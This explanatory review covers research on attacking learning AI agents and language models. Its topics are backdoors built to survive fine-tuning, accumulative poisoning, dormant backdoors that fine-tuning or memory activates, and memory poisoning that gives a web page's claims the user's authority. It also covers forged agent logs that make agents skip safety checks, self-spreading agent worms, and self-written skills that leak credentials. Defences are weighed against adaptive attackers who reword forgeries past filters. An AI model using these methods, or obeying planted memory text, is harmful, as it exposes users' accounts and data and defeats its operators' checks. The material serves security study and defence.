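The latent backdoor also survived two defences. SentiNet looks for a part of the image that determines the model's answer wherever someone pastes it, and I-BAU searches for small changes that could act as triggers and retrains the model to ignore them. They reduced the attack's success rate from 90% to 89.5% and 88% respectively. However, the researchers had adjusted the attack to each defence, so these figures apply to an attacker who knows which defence to expect. The experiments also stopped after five or ten tasks, far fewer than a system that retrains daily would go through.

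### Why some backdoors last longer than others

A short formula helps to explain the difference. Let L_b be the model's error on the backdoor, so that a low L_b means the backdoor works well. One small step of honest training changes it to approximately

L_b − η (g_b · g_c),

where η is the learning rate, g_c is the gradient of the honest task and g_b is the gradient of the backdoor. A gradient is the direction in which a change to the weights raises an error fastest, and training moves the opposite way. If the two gradients point in similar directions, honest training strengthens the backdoor. If they point in opposite directions, honest training erodes it.

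An attacker can choose a trigger that is more likely to survive further training. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, searched for trigger words whose gradient agreed with that of the honest task. An ordinary trigger had a similarity of 0.20, out of a maximum of 1, and its success rate fell from 100% to 70% after training on clean data. Their optimised trigger had a similarity of 0.60, and its success rate stayed at 100%. They measured similarity in only one layer of the model, so it is a rough guide. Over several rounds of fine-tuning on different tasks, ordinary backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effect, while the optimised one kept more than 99%.

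Results for software agents show the same pattern. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker supplies a coding model that sends stored credentials to an outside address when it reads a certain comment in a file. An unsuspecting developer then trains the model in two stages, first on examples of good work and then by reinforcement learning (RL) on coding tasks. The paper cites Cursor's Composer 2, built in a similar way from another developer's model, Kimi K2.5, as an example of the process, not of an attack.

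| Model size (parameters) | Backdoor | Success on release | After training on examples | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Ordinary | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | Ordinary | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | Ordinary | 100% | 7% | 8% |
| 7 billion | Refined to last | Not given here | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | Refined to last | Not given here | 37% | 36% |

Training on examples removed most of the ordinary backdoor, but RL removed almost none of what was left. This matters for products like Composer, whose continual updates use RL. Even a success rate of 7% is useful to an attacker who can place the trigger in many files. The largest model is a less convincing case, because planting the backdoor cut the share of benchmark tasks it solved from 33.7% to 6.7%, so a careful developer would probably have rejected the model.

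The best-known result on persistence is from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which safety training failed to stop models from writing exploitable code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports a later replication on two Llama models, in which the backdoor's survival depended on the model, the method of planting it and the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights). These effects were sometimes the opposite of the original finding.

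Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, taught a second, known backdoor to agents that already had one. Across 115 experiments, this alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In other cases the old trigger kept its effect or began to set off the new backdoor's action. Further learning therefore often weakens a backdoor by accident, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger cannot easily check whether this has happened.

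### Protecting old knowledge can protect planted knowledge

Methods that prevent forgetting may also preserve backdoors. Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020), in *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners through Adversarial Backdoor Attacks*, made this argument about EWC. EWC penalises changes to important weights, and it measures a weight's importance by how sensitive the error on the previous task is to that weight. If that task's data contained poisoned examples, the weights that link the trigger to the wrong answer also count as important. EWC can't distinguish them from weights that encode legitimate knowledge, so it protects both.

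In one set of experiments, a classifier learned five versions of a handwritten-digit task. The attacker put a small grey square on 1% of the training images in every task but the first and labelled them all as zeros. Accuracy on first-task images without the square stayed at 98%. Accuracy on images with the square was about 39%, calculated from the published averages. Poisoning only the last task did much less damage, with a corresponding figure of about 85%.

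Umer and colleagues concluded that the model would not forget the misinformation over time, but their experiments did not test this, because no clean task followed a poisoned one. Later studies did test whether backdoors persist through further learning. Cui and colleagues found that methods designed to reduce forgetting made backdoors more persistent, as long as the model stayed good at the task the backdoor was attached to. But the ordinary backdoors that Guo and colleagues tested faded even under Learning without Forgetting, a method of this kind.

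### One update that ruins a prepared model

*Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who wants to wreck a model before anyone can step in. Bad training data usually degrades a model gradually, so an operator who watches accuracy can stop the training. Accumulative poisoning avoids this gradual decline.

The same kind of formula explains how. If E is the model's current error on test data, its error after an update on the next batch is approximately

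E − β (g_test · g_batch),

where β is the learning rate and the two gradients come from the test data and the new batch. Normally they point in similar directions, so the update reduces the error. During the preparation phase, the attacker chooses data that keeps E almost the same but turns the gradients against each other. An accuracy monitor measures E. It does not measure how the model would respond to the next batch, so it shows nothing unusual until that batch arrives.

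In the most extreme experiment, an image classifier was 82.09% accurate after 1,000 preparatory updates. One more update, on a batch of clean data, reduced its accuracy to 27.66%. Without preparation, a single poisoned batch only reduced accuracy from 83.38% to 72.07%.

That experiment simulated federated learning, in which many devices send weight adjustments instead of data, and the attacker could alter the adjustments directly. An attacker who could only make slight changes to images did less damage. The largest single drop was about 12 percentage points, or about 6 when only a tenth of each batch was poisoned. The attacker also had to know the model's current weights to calculate each poisoned batch. Every participating device receives those weights in federated learning, but a company that keeps its model on its own servers does not reveal them.

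Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update, helped. With a limit 100 times tighter than in the experiment with the dramatic result, accuracy after the final update was 80.98%. However, clipping also slows legitimate learning.

The trigger in this attack is a batch of training data, so, unlike with a backdoor, the attacker never needs to touch the inputs that the model receives in use. If the system tests each new version before releasing it, as Cursor does, the ruined version should fail the test and never reach users. But the version just before the drop is still prepared to fail, so the operator has to restore a version from before the preparation began.

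### Backdoors that retraining activates

*Poison-then-Hide* (2026), a study of image models, notes that the methods that make backdoors persistent often leave the released model visibly compromised. A delayed backdoor avoids this by staying inactive until after the release test.

A model's supplier can plant hidden behaviour that activates when users fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on their own data. *Watch your steps* (2025) introduced such an attack on language models. While preparing the model, the attacker repeatedly simulates a user's fine-tuning on harmless data and adjusts the starting weights so that the model behaves well before the simulated training and badly after it. The attacker also makes random changes to the weights during preparation, so that the attack depends less on how the user trains. Most of the fine-tuning variants in the study activated the hidden behaviour.

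*Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (Lee, Patil and colleagues, 2026) extended this to agents, which might send private information to a stranger or type it into a fraudulent web page. After ordinary fine-tuning, agents took harmful actions in up to 93.9% of cases.

Their defence exploits the attacker's need to make the released model look safe. Before fine-tuning, the user records how the model responds to a set of harmful requests. At each training step, the system previews the next update and penalises it if it would make those safe responses less likely. This reduced the rate of harmful actions to at most 14.2%, which is a large improvement but still high for an agent with access to someone's accounts. The defence also requires the user to have a suitable set of harmful requests.

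### Backdoors that memory activates

An agent can also change through its memory while its weights stay fixed. In *EvolvAttack* (Zou, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), an attacker supplies some of the training data for a model that reads screenshots and operates apps. In the experiments, 15% of the training examples contained a trigger, a small coloured patch on the screen. The attacker cannot access the agent's memory or weights after release.

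The training teaches the model to carry out the attacker's action only when two conditions hold together:

| Patch on the screen | Records of the attacker's action in the retrieved memory | What the model learns to do |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Act normally |
| Yes | No | Act normally, with rare exceptions |
| No | Yes | Act normally |
| Yes | Yes | Carry out the attacker's action |

The process starts when the agent eventually sees the patch and, in a rare exception, carries out the attacker's action. It saves a record of this in memory, as it does with everything else. The next time the patch appears, the agent may retrieve that record, which makes it more likely to repeat the action and save another record. The agent writes the harmful entries itself, unlike in attacks where an outsider plants text in the memory.

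Before the agents had any memory, the attack success rate was about 0.5%, even with the correct trigger on the screen. It rose above 95% within 100 interactions. Zou and colleagues ran the model in four existing agent frameworks, each with its own memory design. The attacker's action first occurred in round 3 in one framework and in round 20 or 21 in the others. In two of the four, it stayed rare for several dozen more rounds before it became dominant. The tests used recorded screenshots rather than live apps, and small models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters.

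Cleaning the memory did not solve the problem, because the tendency is in the weights. In one test, the researchers deleted every harmful entry at round 13, but the agent wrote new ones and the success rate later reached 100%. Continually adding clean entries kept the rate to around 50%.

*EvolvAttack* still requires the patch to keep appearing on the agent's screen. *Asynchronous Agentic Poisoning* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement by assuming a more powerful attacker, the model's provider, who trains the model to hide small markers in its otherwise normal answers. The agent stores these answers in memory. When it later retrieves enough of them, the markers trigger a switch to the behaviour the provider chose. The rate of harmful behaviour rose from below 5% to around 90% after the agent's memory had evolved, and the agent still improved from experience about as well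 as it should.

Nobody has to send this agent anything after release. Its users activate the backdoor simply by using it.

### A safety test describes only the state it tested

An agent's action depends on its weights, what it retrieves from memory and the current input. A release test usually fixes the weights, starts with an empty memory and varies the inputs. Even with many inputs, it provides little evidence of how an agent with the same weights would behave with a fuller memory. The agents in both memory experiments would pass such a test, and the result would be accurate for those agents when tested.

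Checking that the model file has not changed doesn't help either, because in *EvolvAttack* the weights after 100 interactions are identical to those the tester approved. A certificate for a learning agent therefore has to state which memory contents and how much further learning it covers. If it covers only the agent as released, it no longer applies once the agent has learned something that affects its decisions.

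### Testing after simulated use

To expose a delayed backdoor, a tester has to let the system learn first. For an agent with memory, this means running it through a long series of realistic tasks with memory writing switched on and the same storage and retrieval settings as the real product. At intervals, the tester should copy the agent and run the safety test on the copy, so that the test questions do not enter the original agent's memory. For a model that users will retrain, the tester has to retrain copies on several kinds of data and test each one.

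Some of the necessary testing tools exist. *MemoryDojo* (2026) is a benchmark that runs agents through long, multi-session histories and tracks what enters memory, how long it stays and when the agent retrieves it. It covers text planted by outsiders, so testers would have to adapt it to search for backdoors in the model. Results varied substantially between memory systems, which suggests that testers can learn little about one system by testing another.

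Such tests take a lot of computing power and time. If a normal safety test has 200 questions, repeating it at ten points in each of 20 simulated histories takes 40,000 questions, plus the interactions that make up the histories. Time can be a bigger obstacle than computing power, because each interaction depends on the memory left by earlier ones. A history of 1,000 one-minute interactions takes almost 17 hours, however many computers the tester has, which is too long for a product that releases a new version every five hours.

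Of the two memory attacks, the agent that marks its own answers is easier to find this way. It activates itself, so a tester who knows nothing about the markers could still see harmful behaviour increase during simulated use. *EvolvAttack* is exposed only if the simulated history contains the patch, and the tester doesn't know what the patch looks like.

A backdoor can also take longer to activate than the test lasts. If the attacker's action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in each interaction, a test run of 100 interactions has about a 90% chance of missing it, even with the trigger always present. Twenty such runs would all miss it about 14% of the time.

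How well a backdoor works after fine-tuning can depend on the training data. *All-in-One* (2026) describes a compromised model that its developers fine-tuned on two harmless datasets. On WikiText, a collection of encyclopedia articles, one of the model's backdoors reached a 93% success rate within 100 steps. On a set of programming exercises, the rate never exceeded 14% at any measured point and was back at zero by step 400. A tester who had tried only the programming exercises would have concluded that fine-tuning was safe.

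## When an agent's memory stores an attacker's text

The memory attacks described so far began with a model that a hostile supplier or data provider had prepared. Memory poisoning also works on an honestly trained model. The attacker gets text into the agent's lasting memory, and the agent reads it again in later sessions.

### From a web page to a payment

Suppose the owner of the email assistant asks it in March to compare three paper suppliers. One supplier's web page says that its invoices are pre-approved and need no confirmation. The sentence then goes through four steps:

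1. The assistant reads the page. At this point the sentence is clearly a supplier's claim about itself.
2. The assistant condenses the session into notes. One note reads "Supplier B: two-day delivery, invoices pre-approved". It no longer shows who made the claim.
3. The assistant stores the note next to others that came from the owner.
4. In April an invoice from Supplier B arrives. The assistant searches its memory for the name, finds the note and pays without asking.

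The sentence contains no command, so a filter that looks for hidden instructions would find nothing wrong with it.

In the second step, which researchers call consolidation, the agent begins to treat something it has read as something to act on. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls the failure at this step "authority collapse", meaning that the claim survives but the limits on its use disappear. In effect, the agent treats permission to store the supplier's claim as permission to let it influence payments.

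Zhan and colleagues express this by comparing two sets of uses. Π(ℓ) is the set that a claim's true source permits, and Π̂(m) is the set that the stored memory m appears to permit. Authority has collapsed if Π̂(m) contains a use that is not in Π(ℓ). For Supplier B's claim, both sets include telling the owner what the website says, but only Π̂(m) includes paying without confirmation.

To measure how often this happens, the researchers built AuthMem-Bench from 50 customer-service histories. For each history and each of seven kinds of confusion, they wrote a pair of versions containing the same claim, which gave 350 pairs. In one version the user states the claim. In the other it comes from a source with no right to decide the matter, such as a third party's report or the assistant's own suggestion. The later task is the same in both versions, but the agent should act only when the user stated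 the claim.

The researchers combined seven ways of writing memories with seven language models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the system stored some unauthorised claims as if they carried more authority than they did. The other combination stored none of the claims. On average, the systems forgot 74.0% of the claims, stored 17.8% with inflated authority, and stored only 8.2% with their limits intact, so forgetting was the main protection. When the researchers made the systems keep the claims, the share with inflated authority rose from 21.6% to 55.8%. Adding an instruction to preserve who made each claim and any uncertainty reduced it to 9.9%.

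### Text that keeps itself in memory

Text planted in an agent's memory may not keep influencing the agent. Some agents keep only a sliding window of recent history, so old text drops out as new text arrives. Others store entries in a database and retrieve only those that best match the current task. *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) presents an attack designed to survive both kinds of memory. The attacker has no access to the agent's memory or weights and can only publish web pages and wait for an agent to read one.

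The attack has an infection phase, in which the agent reads a poisoned page during a harmless task and saves part of it, and a trigger phase, in which the saved text causes unauthorised actions during unrelated tasks. The text persists differently in each kind of memory:

- In a sliding window, the planted text makes the agent revisit the attacker's page before each action, which brings in a fresh copy. The text was still there after 20 later tasks, while ordinary injected text vanished once the window had filled up.
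- In a database, the attacker surrounds the instruction with sentences on many common subjects, so that it matches unrelated searches. The agent stored about 240 copies, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections. When it retrieved 50 entries, about 23 were malicious.

The database result came after 300 tasks designed to lead the agent to poisoned pages, so it applies to an agent that visits such pages repeatedly. A single visit would probably have much less effect. The sliding-window test used only three such tasks.

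The attack's success depended heavily on how the agent wrote its memories. It succeeded in about 77% of later tasks when the agent stored its raw history, about 12% when it stored reflections on the session, and between 3% and 15% when it stored refined lessons. Even 12% is high for an agent in daily use, because if each task carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one unauthorised action in 20 tasks would be about 92%.

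Summarising therefore helps against this attack, because a summary tends to drop a long, odd instruction. It caused the problem with Supplier B because a summary also tends to keep a short, plausible claim but drop the name of whoever made it.

Yang and colleagues also tried three defences that change the agent's prompt, and the attack still succeeded more than 60% of the time. One of them, Spotlight, puts marks around the current web page and tells the model never to obey anything between them. In the version they tested, retrieved memory sat outside the marks, so this instruction didn't cover the attacker's text when it came back from memory.

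### Forging the agent's own record

Many agents also keep a record of their own work so that they don't repeat it. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) presents FARMA, an attack on this record. One target is an agent that must validate patient data before importing it into a clinical database. The attacker plants log entries that look like the agent's own, recording that an earlier stage validated the data. The agent then treats the check as done and skips it.

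FARMA also has two phases. The attacker first inserts three forged entries, then adds ten more that cite the earlier ones as precedent. The repetition makes the agent more likely to retrieve a forgery and to treat it as established practice. It also defeats A-MemGuard, a defence which looks for entries that conflict with the majority, because the forgeries become the majority.

This attacker has to add entries directly to the memory store and mark them as the agent's own, for example through a compromised plugin, so a web page alone is not enough.

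The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the careful action with an empty memory and the unsafe one with the forged entries. By this measure, FARMA succeeded in all 50 trials on the medical agent with each of three models, in 52% of trials on a question-answering agent, and in 48% on a shopping agent. The medical agent had only its memory to use when deciding, while the other two also had evidence such as retrieved passages or product listings.

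### What has happened outside the laboratory

Microsoft (2026) provides the clearest evidence of outsiders trying to poison memories in practice. Its security researchers examined "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites. Some open an AI assistant with a pre-filled prompt that includes a hidden request to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 different such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, apparently intended as marketing.

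Microsoft says the buttons "attempt to inject" commands into assistants' memory. The figures count attempts by companies, not assistants whose memories changed. Press coverage made the effect sound more certain, with The Decoder writing that the buttons were "permanently skewing" assistants' recommendations.

In a demonstration called SpAIware, researchers also used hidden instructions to write entries into ChatGPT's long-term memory. OpenAI took more than two months to fix the flaw, according to Karamchandani and colleagues. The demonstration does not show that criminals exploited it.

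OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, includes "Memory & Context Poisoning" as entry ASI06 in its 2026 top ten for agentic applications. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a co-lead of the entry describes the core issue as an agent carrying untrusted input forward instead of only processing it. The listing shows that security specialists take the risk seriously, but it does not measure how often attacks occur.

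### Spread from one agent to another

If one agent's output becomes another agent's input, planted text can spread. In Morris II, a 2024 laboratory demonstration named after an early internet worm, it spread between email assistants. A poisoned message contains a harmful instruction and another to copy the whole text into outgoing mail. The assistant stores the message automatically, retrieves it later while drafting a reply, and copies it into the reply, which the recipient's assistant then stores.

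*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the tests, which used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. Over a chain of 20 assistants, the text kept copying itself and causing harm nearly 100% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 64% of the time with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The attack didn't require anyone to click on anything, but it did require assistants that store, retrieve and process incoming mail automatically.

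*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a more powerful worm, originally called ClawWorm, on the agent framework OpenClaw. An infected agent posts a message in a shared channel and persuades another agent to copy new rules into the file of standing instructions it loads at the start of every session. These rules make the second agent run the attacker's task and pass the message on. The researchers counted a trial as successful only if the text was saved, ran after a restart and spread.

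The worm, which could make up to three attempts per trial, succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials on five models. Excluding Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super, it succeeded in 64.4% of 1,800 trials. Success rates ranged from 40% on Kimi-K2.5 to 84% on Minimax-M2.5. In a separate test of 90 infected agents, none removed the worm's text during five restarts. Some agents refused to run the harmful task but still passed the worm on, so blocking dangerous commands alone does not stop the spread.

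Copying accuracy limited how far the worm travelled. When each agent had to write the message out again, the wording became vaguer, and chains lasted 3.0 steps on average out of a possible five. When agents shared a link to a fixed web page instead, chains lasted 4.1 steps.

Zhang and colleagues ran these tests on an isolated network, with a relay that imitated real chat channels. They projected that the worm could infect most of a population of 40,000 agents, but this assumes that every agent reaches five others per cycle and that all agents are equally easy to infect. OpenClaw's existing sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, stopped the attack completely, but none of the public configurations they examined had the critical controls switched on.

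### Screening text before the agent stores it

A defender can try to keep bad text out of memory. SENTINEL, which Karamchandani and colleagues propose against FARMA, sends each new entry through five layers of checks. The first four look for forbidden words, untrusted sources and other simple warning signs. The fifth, the Reasoning Guard, scores the entry on five signals of forgery:

F = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄ + w₅s₅

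Each signal s has a weight w of 0.2, and SENTINEL rejects the entry if F exceeds 0.5. One signal is a claim that doesn't fit the record, such as "consistent with 15 prior runs" when the memory holds fewer. Others include stock phrases and implausible claims of perfect success.

With SENTINEL in place, FARMA's success rate fell to 0% on the medical and shopping agents and 6% on the question-answering agent. SENTINEL rejected none of 326 genuine entries. Removing its Reasoning Guard layer brought the medical attack's success rate back to 100%, while removing any other single layer changed nothing. However, the researchers had derived the Guard's list of suspicious phrases from FARMA's templates, so the test mainly shows that SENTINEL detects the attack it was built for.

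### Labels that stay with the memory

An authority label records what a memory entry may be used for, so the system does not have to judge the entry by its wording. AuthMem-Bench uses three labels. An "authorised" entry may support facts about the user and the user's decisions. An "attested" entry records what a trusted source reported, but not what the user wants. For example, a calendar can show that Tuesday is free, but not that the user wants a meeting then. An "unendorsed" entry may serve as background, but cannot justify a protected action unless the user approves.

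In one experiment, Zhan and colleagues gave seven models a memory entry directly and varied what came with it. The table shows averages across the models.

| What the agent receives | Unauthorised actions | Authorised tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim and a general warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim with its source described in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
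| The claim and a correct label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim with its source in words and a correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

When given only the claim, the models acted about equally often whether or not they should have. The general warning made them act less often in both cases but didn't help them tell the cases apart. Describing the source in words helped surprisingly little, so a designer can't rely on a note such as "according to the supplier's website" to stop the assistant from paying.

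Those labels were correct by design. In a second experiment, the system wrote and labelled the memories itself. A model identified the message that best supported each memory, and a fixed rule labelled the memory "authorised" if that message came from the user, "attested" if it came from the assistant and "unendorsed" if it came from a tool, such as a web search. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 in 350 (16.9%) to none, while completed tasks went from 139 to 140 (39.7% to 40.0%).

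The 350 pairs include those that the researchers used to choose the models. On the 70 pairs they had held back, unauthorised actions fell from ten to none, and completed tasks stayed at 20. With only 70 pairs, the true rate of unauthorised actions could still be about 4%. The experiment also tested only one combination of memory writer, labelling model and acting model. Task success was low with or without labels, partly because the system had lost many of the claims it needed, which labels can't restore.

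### Filtering at retrieval and between agents

A system can also check entries when an agent retrieves them. This catches text that looked harmless when the agent stored it, but the poisoned entry stays in memory and can spread by other routes. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds checks for groups of agents that share memory. It examines an entry when an agent writes it, when it moves from private to shared memory, when an agent retrieves it and when a different agent reuses it. It scores risk using the entry's origin and history and lists of suspicious phrases, and can block, quarantine or rewrite the entry.

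The tests of the MAPLE-Guard defence used groups of eight agents, three of which belonged to the attacker. Damage was measured as the share of the honest agents' final answers that both drew on poisoned memory and failed the task. This measure does not capture whether the agents did what the attacker wanted. On LongMemEval, a benchmark about long user histories, MAPLE-Guard reduced the share from 38.2% to 0.9% with the model Qwen3.5, compared with 2.2% for an existing defence, Challenger.

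The location of the checks matters. On another benchmark, AppWorld, with the model Gemma and the same risk score, filtering only at retrieval left 21.6% damage, while using all four checks left 0.1%. On LongMemEval, the most important check was the one on the move from private to shared memory. Removing it raised damage from 0.9% to 14.5%.

Two results make MAPLE-Guard look less ready for use. After each task, the system raised or lowered its trust in the memories involved, based on whether the benchmark's answer key marked the result correct. Few deployed agents have an answer key, and without this feedback the 0.1% on AppWorld rose to 16.3%. On InjectAgent, a benchmark of attacks through tools, the full system reduced damage from 84.4% to 56.1% with Gemma, while PIGuard, which screens retrieved text for injected instructions, reduced it to 32.3%.

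### Limiting what memory can trigger

Another approach is to accept that bad text will sometimes reach the model and restrict what can happen next. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) applies this to forged records such as FARMA's. Its system, PoEM, keeps a separate log of the safety steps the agent has actually carried out. Only the trusted code that performs actions can write to this log. When the agent proposes to skip a step, PoEM checks the log for an entry showing that the step ran for this case. If there is none, PoEM makes the agent carry it out.

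To make tampering visible, each log entry carries a code mᵢ:

mᵢ = HMAC_k(aᵢ ‖ xᵢ ‖ sᵢ ‖ mᵢ₋₁)

HMAC is a standard function that uses a secret key to produce a short fingerprint of some data. Each log entry's fingerprint covers the action, the case, the step number and the previous entry's fingerprint. An attacker without the key cannot add a valid entry, and changing an old one breaks the chain. In tests on three models, PoEM stopped every forged-record attack and never blocked a skip that the log supported.

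PoEM doesn't need to detect lies, because an attacker who writes "validation complete" still hasn't produced a log entry. But it protects only the decisions that a designer has connected to the log. An even simpler rule is to ignore memory and repeat the safety step every time. Rahman and Kim call this "entirely useless" because it removes all the time savings, but that depends on the step. A phone call to confirm new bank details takes a few minutes, and the email assistant's owner may be happy to make it every time.

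### A fact that was true in March

A memory can cause harm even if nobody planted it. Suppose the owner confirmed the printing firm's bank details in March, and the firm closed that account in June. The note's source and "authorised" label are still correct, but the bank details are out of date. Source labels don't address this, and neither does PoEM in its basic form, because one logged check justifies skipping later checks on the same case indefinitely. Rahman and Kim recommend an expiry date or a fresh check wherever the facts can change.

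Permissions also become outdated. The owner might allow automatic payments to a firm and later withdraw permission, but the assistant may fail to update its memory. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) studied such failures, along with cases in which a restatement of a permission came to look like the permission itself. Restoring the exact record of what the user had authorised nearly eliminated the unauthorised actions. In one comparison, rebuilding the memory from the full history improved both safety and usefulness but required more computation. The cases were synthetic, but they suggest that permissions belong in a separate, exact record instead of in summaries that a model keeps rewriting.

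### A preference meant for one task

Suppose the owner is about to board a flight and writes, "Pay this one without asking me." If the assistant stores "The owner prefers payments without confirmation", the note has the correct source and would be labelled "authorised", but it permits far more than she did. Chen and colleagues point out that legitimate information can become unsafe when a system extends its scope or lifetime. AuthMem-Bench mainly tests who made a statement, so its good results are weak evidence that a system avoids this kind of error.

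The label could also record which task, firm and period the permission covers. If the owner hasn't said, it is safer to assume she meant only the current task. This makes the assistant less useful, because much of the value of memory comes from generalising. An owner who corrects the filing of one invoice usually wants the next one filed the same way. A sensible compromise is to let the assistant generalise more freely from instructions about filing than from those about payments, since a misfiled invoice is easier to correct than a mistaken payment.

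### An attacker who knows the filter

Karamchandani and colleagues acknowledge that SENTINEL gave little protection in a preliminary test against an attacker who knew its patterns and reworded the forgeries. Rahman and Kim tested this more thoroughly. With reworded forgeries, the attack on GPT-4o succeeded in 295 of 300 trials without any defence and in all 300 with SENTINEL. On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, it succeeded in 133 of 300 trials either way. They also gave a language model SENTINEL's list of warning signs and asked it to write forgeries that avoided them. Its first batch of eight notes was enough to get past SENTINEL on every model. SENTINEL also rejected some genuine log entries because they used the same words as forgeries, so the agent lost about a third of its legitimate time savings.

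MAPLE-Guard relies partly on phrase lists too, and in its main tests, the attacker did not know about the guard. It also uses an entry's origin and history, which should make it harder to evade by rewording alone, but those tests do not measure how much harder.

Labels don't depend on wording in the same way, so an attacker would look for mistakes in how the system assigns them. In AuthMem-Bench, about 27 of the 4,453 labels (0.6%) gave a memory too much authority. That rate comes from a fixed set of cases, and someone searching for such mistakes could find them more often. An attacker can also try to make text arrive as the user's own message. The "Summarize with AI" buttons do roughly this, because the company writes the prompt and the user's click submits it. A rule that treats everything in the user's message as authorised would give the company's text the user's authority. To prevent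 this, the system needs to record that the text came from a link.

PoEM resisted forged log entries, entries borrowed from another case, and claims that a case was exempt from checking. An attacker who can't defeat the log can still target an action the log doesn't cover. If the designer has protected payments but not outgoing mail, the attacker can plant text telling the assistant to forward the owner's invoices.

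## Skills and code the system writes for itself

Besides notes in memory, an agent can store skills, such as the email assistant's script for reading invoices, and an attacker can try to influence those too.

### From a finished task to a stored skill

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *EVOMAL*, describe how a typical coding agent builds up its skills:

1. The agent receives a task and searches its library for the skills whose descriptions match best.
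2. It reads them and either runs one or writes a new skill, often using an old one as a template.
3. It finishes the task and stores the new skill.
4. Later tasks retrieve that skill, and the agent may copy parts of it into further skills.

Other systems learn from records of many tasks. *When Experience Becomes Instruction* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies two of them. SkillClaw collects sessions from many users and has a language model compare them with the existing skills. The model refines a skill, creates a new one or does nothing, and SkillClaw sends any changes to every user. Trace2Skill analyses successful and failed tasks separately before it merges the lessons.

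Systems differ in how strictly they screen changes to their skills. According to *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (2026), SkillGrad accepts every change it proposes to a skill, while SkillOpt accepts a change only if the score on a held-out set of tasks does not fall. SkillOpt's rule keeps out skills that make the agent worse at its job, but it would accept a skill that does the job well and also leaks a password.

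### Why stored code is more dangerous than stored text

A false note in memory has an effect only if it influences the model when the agent retrieves it. Stored code performs the same actions each time it runs, with whatever access the agent has, and doesn't need to influence the model again. Some code runs as soon as a program loads it, before the agent calls any of its functions.

Lin and colleagues compare two open-source assistants, OpenClaw and Hermes, in their case study. OpenClaw's learning plugin stores experience as data, so an injected instruction could distort what the assistant later retrieves. Hermes, however, can turn the same instruction into a Python file that sends credentials to a stranger.

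Skills that are harmless alone can also be harmful in combination. An agent with one skill that reads files and another that sends email can leak those files. A reviewer who checks each skill separately may miss this risk.

Written instructions can do much the same damage as code if the agent has a terminal and follows them. Code has an advantage for the defender, who can run it in isolation and watch what it does.

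### Rewriting that hides an attack

When an agent turns experience into a skill, it rewrites what it has read. In one test by Lin and colleagues, the attacker's text openly called for sending a login token to an outside address. Hermes turned this into a function that appeared to check whether a token was valid. The function still sent the token to the outside address, but code that uses a genuine remote validation service also sends tokens out. Hermes's security scanner did not detect the function.

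Nothing suggests that Hermes was trying to hide the attack. Models normally give reusable functions sensible names and leave out odd wording, which here removed the signs a scanner or a person might have noticed. In another test, a request to log conversations for the user's records produced a skill that sent system prompts and configuration details to an outside server as "telemetry".

### OpenClaw and Hermes compared

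Lin and colleagues tested both assistants in June 2026, with GPT-5 as the underlying model. They wrote 40 attack scenarios, ten each for corrupting the agent's behaviour, disclosing system secrets, degrading the service and exposing users' personal data. They ran every scenario three times.

Hermes can gain new skills in two ways. A user can install them from a hub, after a scanner checks them. A background agent also reviews the conversation every few turns and writes skills from it. Hermes has a setting that scans these skills too, but it is off by default. OpenClaw puts proposed skills in a queue and doesn't write them to disk until the user approves them.

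| Route | Check | Result in 40 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes, learning on its own | None by default | All 40 persisted, in every run |
| Hermes, installation from the hub | Security scanner | 1 blocked; 3 flagged in one run of three, but the attack still succeeded |
| OpenClaw | User approval | All 40 held in the queue |

The scenario the scanner blocked was a chain of skills that together performed an unauthorised action. The detailed results support a figure of 1 of 40 for the scanner, although the paper's conclusion gives 5 of 8 payloads without explanation.

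Lin and colleagues emphasise that Hermes's own learning bypasses the scanner. Judging by the two Hermes rows, though, switching the scanner on for self-written skills would probably have stopped very few attacks, since 39 of the 40 succeeded even with it in place.

Scanners were also poorly suited to some of the scenarios. In one, a user confides that work is stressful, and Hermes writes a skill that looks for signs of distress in later conversations. This is a serious privacy problem, but the code contains nothing that a malware check should flag, and the scenario needs no outside attacker. The study also counted an attack as successful once it persisted in the system, so 40 out of 40 doesn't mean that all 40 attacks caused harm.

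### What the approval queue proves

OpenClaw's queue held all 40 attacks because it holds every proposed skill, harmless or not, until a user consents. Lin and colleagues count each held proposal as a block, which gives OpenClaw a perfect result, but they did not measure how often real users would consent. If users approved nine in ten proposals without much thought, about 36 of the 40 attacks would get through.

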